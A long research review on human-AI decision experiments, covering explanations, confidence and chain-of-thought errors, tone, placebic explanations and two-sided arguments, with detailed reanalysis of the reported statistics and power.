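The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. Transparency still made people worse at correcting the error, so the effect does not depend on that step. Half of the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency had no significant effect in this group, and the researchers concluded that the warning had removed the problem.

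This conclusion rests on one result being significant and the other not, which does not show that the two differ. The experiment included two invented apartments, and a direct comparison can be calculated for each. For the one already described, the effect of transparency fell from 0.37 standard deviations without the warning to zero with it, a change of 2.6 standard errors. For the other, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, it fell from 0.35 to 0.16, a change of 1.3 standard errors. The warning clearly helped people in general to correct the model (p < 0.001 for both apartments), but it is less certain whether it cancels the harmful effect of transparency.

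Having a model affected people's price predictions more than how the model was presented. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made much smaller errors than people without one, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations in the first experiment. But they made larger errors than people without a model on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced by about half a million dollars. Changing the adviser's name had little effect. In the third experiment, 197 people saw the opaque model's predictions attributed to a "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as others followed the "Model".

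### Explanations when the AI is no better than its users

The price model was more accurate than its users, so they would have done better on average by copying it. In such cases, anything that makes people follow the model more often also makes them more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was also more accurate than people in the earlier studies that reported explanations improved decisions. In one, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time, so it would have been better to use the AI without the people.

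They therefore chose tasks on which the AI and its users were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions like those used for admission to US law schools. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right. There were 1,626 participants, around 100 per condition. They earned a bonus for accuracy, and on the reviews they could not earn an extra bonus just by copying the AI.

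The study had two baselines. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as 63%, but no explanation. The comparison with this second group is the demanding one, because a confidence score already warns people when to be careful. The other groups saw the answer, the confidence and one of several explanations:

- For reviews, the basic explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer.
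- A two-sided version also highlighted words that counted towards the opposite answer.
- An adaptive version showed the second set of highlights only when the AI's confidence was low.
- For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the AI's answer, including when it was wrong.

AI advice with a confidence score raised accuracy on beer reviews from 82% to 89%, above the AI's own 84%. Accuracy was 88% when the basic explanation was added (p = 0.24). None of the explanations significantly improved on the confidence score alone in any task, and the one-sided and two-sided versions did not differ significantly.

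With 100 people per group, the smallest detectable difference is 0.4 standard deviations. Each person judged 50 reviews, so accuracy varied little between people and this difference was only about 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the basic explanation's effect on accuracy for beer reviews runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 0.6, so the study was large enough to rule out a useful improvement on that task. The logic test, however, had only 20 questions. Luck alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points.

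Bansal and colleagues then split the results by whether the AI was right. On beer reviews and logic questions, the basic explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A pilot with 50 people per condition had shown the same pattern. The researchers concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

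This is the study's best-known result, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on overall accuracy. The researchers tested the overall differences for significance but reported no such test when they separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Each person saw only eight reviews on which the AI was wrong, so one review changed their score on those cases by 12.5 points. With 100 people per group, the smallest detectable difference in that score is around 7 points. The pattern also differed on book reviews, where the basic explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

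The researchers plausibly suggest that the exception arose because the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were easy to see. It failed on reviews that most people working alone got right, so participants may have learned to discount it. Of those whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the logic questions. If the researchers are right, an explanation is most likely to mislead people when they could not have found the error themselves.

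Participants were more likely to call the AI's help useful when the adaptive version showed highlights chosen by an expert than when they saw only confidence scores, but they were not significantly more accurate. The shares who found it useful were 70% and 57% for beer reviews, 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. The researchers had not planned this comparison of opinions and did not test it. The three gaps combined are about four standard errors from zero, which is hard to dismiss as chance even though this version was one of the most popular of several.

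### Explaining a verdict or explaining doubt

An explanation that supports the AI's answer may persuade people even when the answer is wrong. Explaining the AI's uncertainty might help. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) first reported an experiment on this idea, which Sun (2026) includes in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The team expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful than explanations of a verdict and to reduce overreliance.

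The 208 participants each saw eight factual claims. For each claim an AI system gave a verdict of true or false, and a certainty score. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged it false with 31% certainty. What people saw next depended on their condition:

- The 70 people in the uncertainty condition read which passages in the evidence had raised or lowered the AI's certainty.
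- The 69 people in the verdict condition read why the evidence supported the verdict, for example that a well-placed windmill repays its energy within three years.
- The 69 people in the control condition read a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty score.

Everyone could also open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. The baseline system therefore already showed its certainty and its evidence, and the experiment measured what a written explanation added.

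The AI was right about four claims and wrong about four. Participants chose between using its prediction and doing more research. In early trials, they had instead judged whether each claim was true or false, but they concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The new question made them judge the AI, but someone who thinks the AI is probably right and wants to make sure will choose more research, which the analysis counts as not relying on the AI.

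| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated reliance (10–50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |

The conditions did not differ significantly in overall reliance (p = 0.16) or overreliance (p = 0.31). The explanations also did not make people noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong, since the difference between the first two rows hardly changed.

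The team had calculated that 207 people would give 90% power to detect a medium-sized effect. The smallest detectable difference between any two conditions is 0.48 standard deviations. The reported test implies that individual rates of overreliance had a standard deviation of about 28 points, partly because each person saw only four wrong verdicts. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a difference in overreliance of about 13 points or more, and a change in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong of about 18 points or more.

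Sun concludes that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. People who read an explanation of the verdict used wrong predictions 4 points more often than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 13 points. An increase of 10 points would still fit the data, but it is unlikely that the increase was as large as in the 2025 loan experiment, where a chat interface raised agreement with wrong advice by about 17 points. People who read about the AI's uncertainty overrelied 7 points less than those who read about its verdict. This is the direction expected under the hypothesis that motivated the study, but the difference is only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

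The explanations had larger effects on how much people read and how helpful they found the text. People in the control group were much more likely to open all the documents (*d* of about 0.6 compared with either explanation group), so the explanations probably replaced some of the reading. People also rated both types of explanation as more helpful than the control text (3.8 and 3.9 compared with 3.3 on a five-point scale).

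Participants used the AI's prediction 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low. But this comparison rests on four high-certainty claims and four low-certainty claims, which also differed in subject and plausibility, so confirming the result would require testing more claims rather than more participants.

### Correlations with opposite signs

After the task, participants rated ten statements about the system, such as whether it was honest and whether they would act on its information. Warren and colleagues called the total, which ranges from 10 to 50, a measure of trust, and Sun renamed it subjective reliance. Across all 208 people, the total correlated at 0.425 with how often they used the AI's predictions, and each additional point was associated with 0.91 percentage points more use. This is consistent with the idea that people who think well of a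 system follow it more.

Both texts also report that the correlation between the same two measures was negative within every condition: −0.35 with explanations of uncertainty, −0.17 with explanations of the verdict and −0.35 with no explanation. A correlation can reverse in this way when researchers combine groups. Suppose that, within each of two hospitals, the doctors who rate an AI more highly use it slightly less. If the doctors at one hospital rate the AI much more highly and use it much more than those at the other, the combined data will still show a positive correlation.

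The correlation can be negative within each group but positive overall only if the groups' averages lie far apart. In the fact-checking experiment, the averages were close together, ranging from 32.0 to 33.9 on the rating scale and from 52% to 58% for use of the AI's predictions. Given how much individuals varied, such small differences could shift the overall correlation by only about 0.01. If the three negative correlations were right, the overall correlation would have to be close to −0.29 and could not be 0.425, so at least one of the reported results must be wrong.

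The three negative correlations probably describe how often people said they had used the evidence, and someone attached them to the wrong measure. Sun reports a correlation of −0.29 between the ratings and this use of evidence, which is also the average of the three correlations, weighted by group size. If so, the results are consistent, with people who thought less of the AI following it less and relying more on the documents. Only the original data could confirm this.

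Whatever the three correlations measure, it would be tempting to conclude that explanations of the verdict weaken the relationship. The correlation in that condition was not significant (p = 0.18), while the other two were (p = 0.003 for each). The direct test uses Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

The transformed value has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of people. The correlations of −0.35 and −0.17 become −0.365 and −0.172, which are 0.194 apart. With 70 and 69 people, the standard error of the difference is √(1/67 + 1/66) = 0.173. The difference is therefore 1.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.26). A test of all three correlations together gives p = 0.44.

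The data provide no good evidence that the correlations differ, but the groups were too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference. With groups of this size, an experiment could reliably distinguish a correlation of −0.35 only from one of about 0.12 or higher. Distinguishing −0.35 from −0.17 with 80% power would require about 420 people per condition, six times as many as there were.

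### Comparing the types of explanation

The three studies measured the effect of explanations against different alternatives, and with different precision.

| Study | What the baseline group saw | People per condition | Smallest detectable difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The same model with its formula hidden | 147–256 | 0.25–0.32 |
| Bansal and colleagues | The AI's answer and its confidence | About 100 | 0.40 |
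| Sun | The AI's verdict and certainty, with the evidence available | 69 or 70 | 0.48 |

In all three studies, the way the AI was presented affected what people understood, read or liked more than how appropriately they relied on it. People who saw a short formula could predict the model's output far better, and people who read explanations of a verdict opened fewer documents and rated the explanations as more helpful than the control group rated its one-sentence text. None of the studies showed that people also got better at telling right advice from wrong. A designer who picks an explanation because users understand or like it can't assume from these studies that users will make better decisions with it.

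In two of the studies, people in the comparison group already had a way to check the advice, either a confidence score or a pair of source documents. The explanation had to improve on that help, so neither result shows that explanations are useless to people who lack it.

The studies provide less evidence about which type of explanation is best. The clearest difference concerns the amount of detail. In both experiments that measured it, people who saw the eight-input formula priced ordinary apartments less accurately than people in the other model conditions, by about 0.2 and 0.45 standard deviations. This analysis was unplanned, but the second experiment replicated the result. One-sided and two-sided highlights did not differ significantly, and neither did explanations of a verdict and explanations of uncertainty.

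The last comparison most needs a larger study. If explaining uncertainty instead of the verdict reduces overreliance by 7 points, it would help a newsroom that checks hundreds of claims a week. A study with the same eight claims would need about 230 people per condition to detect a difference of that size with 80% power.

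## Showing the model's reasoning, with errors and in different tones

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in a series of steps called a chain of thought. This text reads like an explanation, but its steps can be wrong even when the answer is right. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning and trust the model less because of them, and whether a confident tone makes the errors harder to notice.

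### What one participant saw

The researchers recruited 800 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw one everyday moral situation, made up of a photograph and a short description, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict. In an invented example, the photograph shows a car in a parking space with a wheelchair symbol, and the description says that the driver has no permit but will only be five minutes. The clean version of the reasoning might read:

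1. The car is in a space reserved for disabled people.
2. The driver has no permit.
3. People who need the space cannot use it while she is there.
4. Parking there is morally wrong.

Three other versions each contained one error:

- An omission left out a step that the verdict depended on, such as the third.
- A contradiction reversed a step. The third might become "Nobody who needs the space is affected", with the verdict still "morally wrong".
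- A hallucination added an invented detail, such as a man in a wheelchair waiting beside the car.

Half of the participants saw a verdict that matched the majority view recorded for that situation, which the researchers counted as correct, and half saw the opposite. Two verdicts and four kinds of reasoning made eight groups of about 100 people each. The researchers also varied the tone by having GPT-4 add words that expressed more or less certainty. A hedged version might say that the driver "may" be blocking someone who needs the space, a neutral version that she "probably" is, and a confident version that she "clearly" is.

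Participants then said, in this order, whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the model's final judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review. They answered the last two questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who spotted the contradiction in the parking example but disapproved of the driver might answer yes, 6 and 3.

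### Which errors people noticed

The table averages over both verdicts and all three tones. The intervals for the share of people who reported an error assume 200 people per row.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | 95% interval | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 10–21% | 4.2 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 33–46% | 4.0 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63–75% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
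| Hallucination | 66.3% | 60–73% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

People reported omissions much less often than the other errors. The gaps of 27 and 30 percentage points are more than five standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The wording of the question may partly explain participants' low score on omissions, because a missing step is arguably neither a factual nor a logical error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. They also gave the same reasoning to an AI judge, which reported 31% of omissions when asked the participants' question and 79% when given definitions of the three kinds of error. Its rate of false alarms on clean reasoning was 20% both times. People might not improve as much with better instructions, but their low score does not prove that they failed to notice the missing steps.

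### Whether a missing step lowers trust

Average trust fell from 3.23 to 2.86 with omissions, although Park and colleagues write that omissions left trust largely unchanged. The published confidence intervals extend about 0.2 points to either side of each average, which implies a standard error of about 0.16 for the difference. The fall of 0.37 points is therefore 2.3 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.02).

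That is evidence of a modest loss of trust. The standard error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the fall is about 0.23 standard deviations. With 200 people per group, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is 0.28 standard deviations, and it would miss a true effect of 0.23 more than a third of the time.

The paper's appendix shows what the average conceals:

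| Reasoning | Agreement, correct verdict | Agreement, incorrect verdict | Trust, correct verdict | Trust, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.86 | 2.54 | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 5.15 | 2.81 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 4.62 | 2.45 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 4.68 | 2.07 | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Omissions lowered trust by 0.73 points when the verdict was correct, but not at all when it was incorrect. The difference between these two effects is at least 2.3 standard errors from zero, even if ratings within each group varied as much as ratings overall. Trust in incorrect verdicts was already low, but contradictions and hallucinations lowered it further, so ratings still had some room to fall.

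This split may explain why the researchers saw little change. Their statistical model includes the verdict, the kind of error, the tone and all the interactions between them. Depending on how the variables are coded, the coefficient for omissions in such a model can measure their effect for only one kind of verdict. That effect is almost exactly zero for incorrect verdicts and a fall of 0.73 for correct ones.

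The average effect would remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Park and colleagues used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Among the six pairs of reasoning types, the comparison between clean reasoning and omissions has the fifth smallest p-value, so Holm's method would double it, from about 0.02 to 0.04.

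Average agreement, by contrast, fell by only about 0.2 points with omissions. A comparison that ignores whether the verdict was correct could not distinguish this from zero, because people agreed so much more with correct verdicts that this difference alone makes the standard error at least 0.14 points. The average again combines two different results. With omissions, agreement fell by 0.71 points for correct verdicts and rose by 0.27 for incorrect ones. If ratings in each group had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the fall would be 3.3 standard errors from zero and the rise only 1.3, so the rise could easily be chance.

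Whether the verdict was correct affected trust more than any error in the reasoning did. Averaged over the four kinds of reasoning, trust was 3.57 for correct verdicts and 1.73 for incorrect ones, a gap of 1.8 points. The most damaging error, hallucination, lowered trust by about 1 point. This supports the paper's main claim that people judged the model largely by whether they agreed with it. Judging it this way need not be careless, because someone who thinks a moral verdict is wrong has good reason not to let the system make such judgments alone, even if its reasoning looks sound.

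Park and colleagues also suggest that agreement makes people less likely to examine the reasoning. People who agreed more reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29), but this could be because finding an error made people agree less. Randomly assigning the verdict doesn't rule this out, because the experiment could not also assign how much people agreed.

### Confident and hedged wording

Models' reasoning often uses confident language. Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models released in 2023 and 2024, and found words such as "definitely" in 23 to 36% of outputs and words such as "might" in only 4 to 9%. The next table shows how people responded to each tone, weighting correct and incorrect verdicts equally.

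| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 49.0% | 3.79 | 2.64 |
| Neutral | 50.3% | 3.82 | 2.68 |
| Confident | 41.6% | 3.72 | 2.65 |

People reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, about 267 people saw each tone, and the difference of 8.7 percentage points between confident and neutral wording is about 2.3 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.02), after allowing for the verdict and the kind of error. That p-value is slightly above the 0.017 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for the three pairs of tones. Park and colleagues, who used a more detailed model, treat the effect as significant after correction.

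It is less clear that confident wording makes people worse at finding errors. The averages in the table match those across all four kinds of reasoning, including the clean kind, so they count false alarms as well as real errors. If confident wording makes people report fewer errors of any sort, it also reduces false alarms about clean reasoning. To show that people became worse at telling faulty reasoning from clean reasoning, the researchers would have to compare the drop in reported errors for each.

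They also report that confident wording lowered detection of omissions by up to 10 percentage points, more than for other errors. This is a claim about an interaction between tone and error type, but only about 67 people saw each combination. With groups that small, a 10-point drop has a standard error of at least 8 points. Testing the interaction means subtracting the drop for another kind of error, which makes the standard error larger still.

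The experiment can rule out a large effect of tone on trust. Trust was 0.03 points lower with confident wording than with neutral wording, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.24. An equivalence test with bounds of 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.32 points, would find the two wordings equivalent, because the 90% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.20. Agreement ratings probably varied more than trust ratings. If their standard deviation was 2 points, the experiment can rule out an increase in agreement of more than about 0.25 points and a decrease of more than about 0.45.

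A smaller effect on trust remains possible, and there is reason to expect one because reports of errors correlated with trust at −0.45. That correlation implies that people who reported an error rated their trust about 1.4 points lower than people who did not. If confident wording affected trust only by hiding errors, the drop of 8.7 percentage points in reports would raise trust by about 0.13 points. That increase is well within the interval, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,600 people per tone, ten times as many as the experiment had. The data therefore cannot show that people missed more errors without trusting the model more.

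Research on other tasks has found that tone affects behaviour. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied too much on answers that expressed strong certainty in every language tested. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) compared film recommendations, second opinions and predictions of whether offenders would reoffend. It found that the influence of tone varied with the AI's role and that older users were more susceptible to it. The wording may have had less influence on Park's participants because they could look at the photograph and consult their own moral views.

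### One rating per person, in a fixed order

Each participant judged one scenario, so the 800 ratings are independent. The researchers also used 400 scenarios, so the results do not depend on a handful of examples, whereas those of the fact-checking experiment could, because it used eight claims.

The disadvantage is that a single rating is noisy. If each person had rated ten scenarios of the same kind, and any two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, a group of 200 would have given averages as precise as those from about 540 people who rated one scenario each. The standard error for the effect of omissions would have fallen from 0.16 to about 0.10. But a person who has just read a blatant contradiction will probably read the next argument more suspiciously. The same problem arises when researchers show one person advice both with and without explanations.

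The study also measured trust with a single question, so an unusual reading of it could not be averaged out across several items. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes growing criticism of self-reported trust, partly because people misinterpret rating-scale items. Even the paper describes the trust question in two ways. Its main text gives the wording about judgments without human review, while its appendix describes a rating of how much participants trusted the response overall. Someone could trust a particular response about a parked car without wanting the system to judge other people unsupervised.

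The order of the questions may also have affected the trust ratings. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before they rated trust. Someone who has just reported an error may feel that a high trust rating would be inconsistent, and someone who has just found none may feel the same about a low rating. Both reactions would widen the trust gap between clean and faulty reasoning and strengthen the correlation between reporting errors and distrust. The error question may also have prompted people to look for faults that they would have ignored in everyday use.

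Random assignment does not solve this problem, because everyone answered in the same order. The researchers could have asked half of the participants about trust first. If this halved the effect of contradictions on trust, from 0.9 points to 0.45, detecting the change would take about 400 people in each of four groups (clean or contradictory reasoning, with the trust question first or last). Omissions have a smaller effect, so detecting the same proportional change would take about 2,300 people per group.

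### No reasoning, clean reasoning or empty reasoning

Park and colleagues warn that chains of reasoning can foster blind trust, but no group in their experiment saw only the verdict. The experiment can therefore show how errors in the reasoning affect trust, compared with clean reasoning, but not whether people would have trusted the model less if it had given no reasoning. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) recommends a baseline without explanations, especially when it is unclear whether explanations affect the outcome.

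In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge AI answers to eight difficult problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Four of the answers were right. One group saw only the answers, while another also saw the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1. Participants who saw the reasoning accepted 75% of right answers, compared with 60% in the answer-only group. Both groups accepted 54% of wrong answers.

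Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. With the raw reasoning, however, average acceptance rose only for right answers, which suggests a more favourable effect. With only 25 people per condition, the smallest difference the experiment could detect was about 0.8 standard deviations. The estimated improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones was about 15 percentage points, only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the experiment doesn't firmly support either conclusion.

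Comparing people who see the model's reasoning with people who see none also can't show why trust rises, if it does. People may have found the reasons convincing, or they may have responded to the mere presence of an explanation. To separate these possibilities, researchers can give a third group a text that sounds like an explanation but contains no reasons, called a placebic explanation after the placebo in medical trials.

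The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, compared explanations in a mock app that recommended meals for weight loss. Thirty people planned a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second read empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third read that the app used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional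 values, and saw how certain the app was.

Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who read empty explanations and ten who read real ones. The difference between two and nine is significant even in groups of ten (p ≈ 0.005), although this was one of several questions. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. This tie is weak evidence that the two texts were equally effective, because with groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference extends more than 40 percentage points in each direction.

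The supposedly empty text included a promise that the recommended meals would work better than the alternatives because the algorithm had chosen them. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to this promise rather than to the mere form of an explanation.

Eiband and colleagues proposed using empty explanations as a baseline, perhaps alongside a group that gets no explanation. The fact-checking experiment that Sun describes came close to this, because its control text only repeated the verdict and certainty score. Participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.78 out of 7 with that text, and 5.78 and 5.70 with the two real explanations (p = 0.65).

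In later experiments, meaningless explanations did not always raise trust. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Unlike empty explanations, bogus or senseless ones may give people a reason to doubt the system. Even sound explanations can lower trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a software agent's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation, and the researchers suspected that the text was too long or complex.

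Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Without Usefulness* that including an explanation raised readers' confidence, whatever its content. The readers were language models standing in for people, so the result is only a hypothesis about human readers.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes the largest of these human experiments that reports its group sizes. In it, 189 people practiced choosing the best age to claim US Social Security, the public pension. After each practice case, one group of 63 read a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another group of 63 read that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which added nothing to the answer on the screen. The rest read no explanation. Everyone then took a test without help.

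People were about equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty. An equivalence test with bounds of half a point on a seven-point scale was only just significant (p = 0.048). Shymanski and colleagues did not ask the group without explanations how satisfied they were, so the result does not show that empty explanations satisfy people more than no explanations.

The test scores depended on the content of the explanations, but the measured benefit also depended on the choice of control group. The average error was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with empty ones. Useful explanations were significantly better than empty ones (p = 0.003) but not significantly better than none (p = 0.07). The empty text may have distracted people slightly, or that group may have done worse by chance. A study that compared useful explanations only with empty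 ones would have reported a significant benefit of 0.53 years, while one that compared them only with no explanations would have reported a non-significant benefit of 0.35 years.

The researchers also concluded that empty explanations and no explanations led to equivalent test errors, but their equivalence bounds were half a year, wider than the whole benefit of useful explanations over none. Ruling out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between these two control groups would take about 430 people per group, almost seven times as many as they had.

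## Showing arguments for both answers

A rationale normally supports only the answer the AI recommends. A model can instead write a case for both possible answers and leave the person to choose. At least one of the two cases must contain a mistake, and comparing them might help a reader find it. Earlier work in psychology suggested that people rely less on their existing beliefs when they have to consider the alternative.

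Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in the first of two preregistered experiments in *Confirmation bias*. They study scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check answers from a model that knows more than they do. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, so mistakes that people cannot spot can affect how later models behave.

### Four hard questions

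The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For Lojban, participants had to pick which of two sentences was grammatical. Participants got only 55% right on their own. The researchers also put the questions directly to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and they call its answers guesses. The model had guessed correctly on exactly three of each person's four questions. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

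For each question, people first stated how likely they thought each answer was. Half of them then read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. Next, everyone questioned the model freely, without using the internet, and then stated new probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

The experiment also tested a financial incentive. Half of each group knew they would earn £6 if a model that imitated their way of asking questions became at least ten percentage points more accurate. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people followed the model. Nobody earned the bonus, although one participant's method fell short by 0.1 percentage points.

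### Weaker movement towards the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues measured reliance as movement towards the model's guess, in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 2 at 88%. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% is a much larger step than going from 50% to 59%.

People who read both arguments moved 1.07 towards the guess on average, and the others moved 1.60. Someone who began at 50% would end at 74% with the smaller shift and 83% with the larger one. The effect was significant in all three analyses that tested it (p ≤ 0.02).

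Relying less on the AI helps only if people do so mostly when its answers are wrong. The next table separates right guesses from wrong ones, using averages calculated from the reported regression results.

| Movement towards the guess (log-odds) | Without arguments | With arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guess was right | 1.75 | 1.28 | −0.47 |
| The guess was wrong | 1.16 | 0.44 | −0.72 |

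The arguments reduced movement towards both right and wrong guesses. The reduction was 0.25 larger for wrong guesses, in the direction the researchers had predicted, but this interaction was far from significant (p = 0.48). The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.35, so the experiment could reliably detect only an interaction of about 1.0 or more, four times the estimate.

An exploratory analysis of accuracy was more favourable. When the model's guess was wrong, people who had read the arguments were more likely to end up with the right answer (p < 0.001). Each person saw only one such question, so the comparison uses about 96 answers per group. With that many answers, an ordinary test would give a p-value this small only if the gap were about 23 percentage points or more. These questions were a quarter of the total, so a gap that large would by itself raise overall accuracy by almost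 six points. Overall accuracy was only four points higher with arguments, so people who read them probably did slightly worse on the questions that the model got right.

The arguments did not significantly improve discernment in log-odds, but they clearly helped accuracy on the model's errors. This may be because an answer counts as correct as soon as the person gives it more than 50%. When the model was right, most people finished well above 50%, so somewhat weaker persuasion changed few of their answers, but when it was wrong they finished closer to 50%, where the same weakening could move them across it. A text that merely made people more hesitant could therefore produce both results.

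People answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions for which the model's guess was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model's replies in conversation supported the right answer instead. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced together the answer from them, or did both.

Hesitation makes people's probability estimates less accurate when the model is usually right. The Brier score measures this error by squaring the distance between each probability and the truth, so confident mistakes raise it most and lower scores are better. It averaged 0.376 with arguments and 0.329 without, a significant difference (p = 0.006). The scores appear to add up the squared errors for both answers. On that scale, someone who gave the model's guess 75% every time would score 0.375, almost the same as the group with arguments. Recchia and colleagues point out that the group without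 arguments deferred more confidently to a model that was right three times out of four, and that the result might not hold with a less reliable one.

### One group significantly below the model, the other not

People working with the model were less accurate than the model alone (71% against 75%), though Recchia and colleagues had hoped they would be more accurate. The researchers then tested each group separately against the model.

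| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without arguments (69%) against the model (75%) | −6 | −10 to −2 | 0.003 |
| With arguments (73%) against the model (75%) | −2 | −6 to 2 | 0.37 |
| With arguments against without | 4 | −2 to 10 | 0.17 |

The first two rows invite the conclusion that the arguments brought people up to the model's level. But neither row compares the groups with each other. The last row does, and it can be calculated from the published intervals. Each group's accuracy has a 95% interval of four points either side, so its standard error is about 2.04 points. The standard error of the difference is

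√(2.04² + 2.04²) ≈ 2.9 points.

The 4-point difference is 1.4 standard errors from zero, and its confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10. The group with arguments gave about 15 more correct answers out of 384. The data are consistent with a substantial benefit, no benefit or a small loss.

Results can easily differ in this way even if the arguments have no effect. A group of this size falls significantly below 75% if its measured accuracy is under about 71%. Suppose both groups would average exactly 71% in the long run. Each would then have an even chance of landing on either side of the cut-off. In half of all such experiments, only one group would be significantly worse than the model, and in half of those it would be the group without arguments.

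The paper's own result for its hypothesis about accuracy is also non-significant (p = 0.43), and its discussion reports no overall benefit from the arguments. The hypothesis was that the group shown the arguments would improve more than the other group, but this p-value seems to test whether the groups differed before anyone had read an argument. It comes from a model of accuracy before and after the conversation, and the coefficient (−0.12) fits the initial gap, when accuracy was about 53% in the group that would see the arguments and 56% in the other. The group shown the arguments did gain more, about 20 points compared with 13 in the other group, but testing that difference in the same kind of model gives a p-value of roughly 0.15.

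On another preregistered measure, the arguments group gained slightly less confidence in the correct answer. The log-odds that people gave to that answer rose by about 0.85 with arguments and 1.02 without (p = 0.38). The arguments group had slightly more correct answers, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

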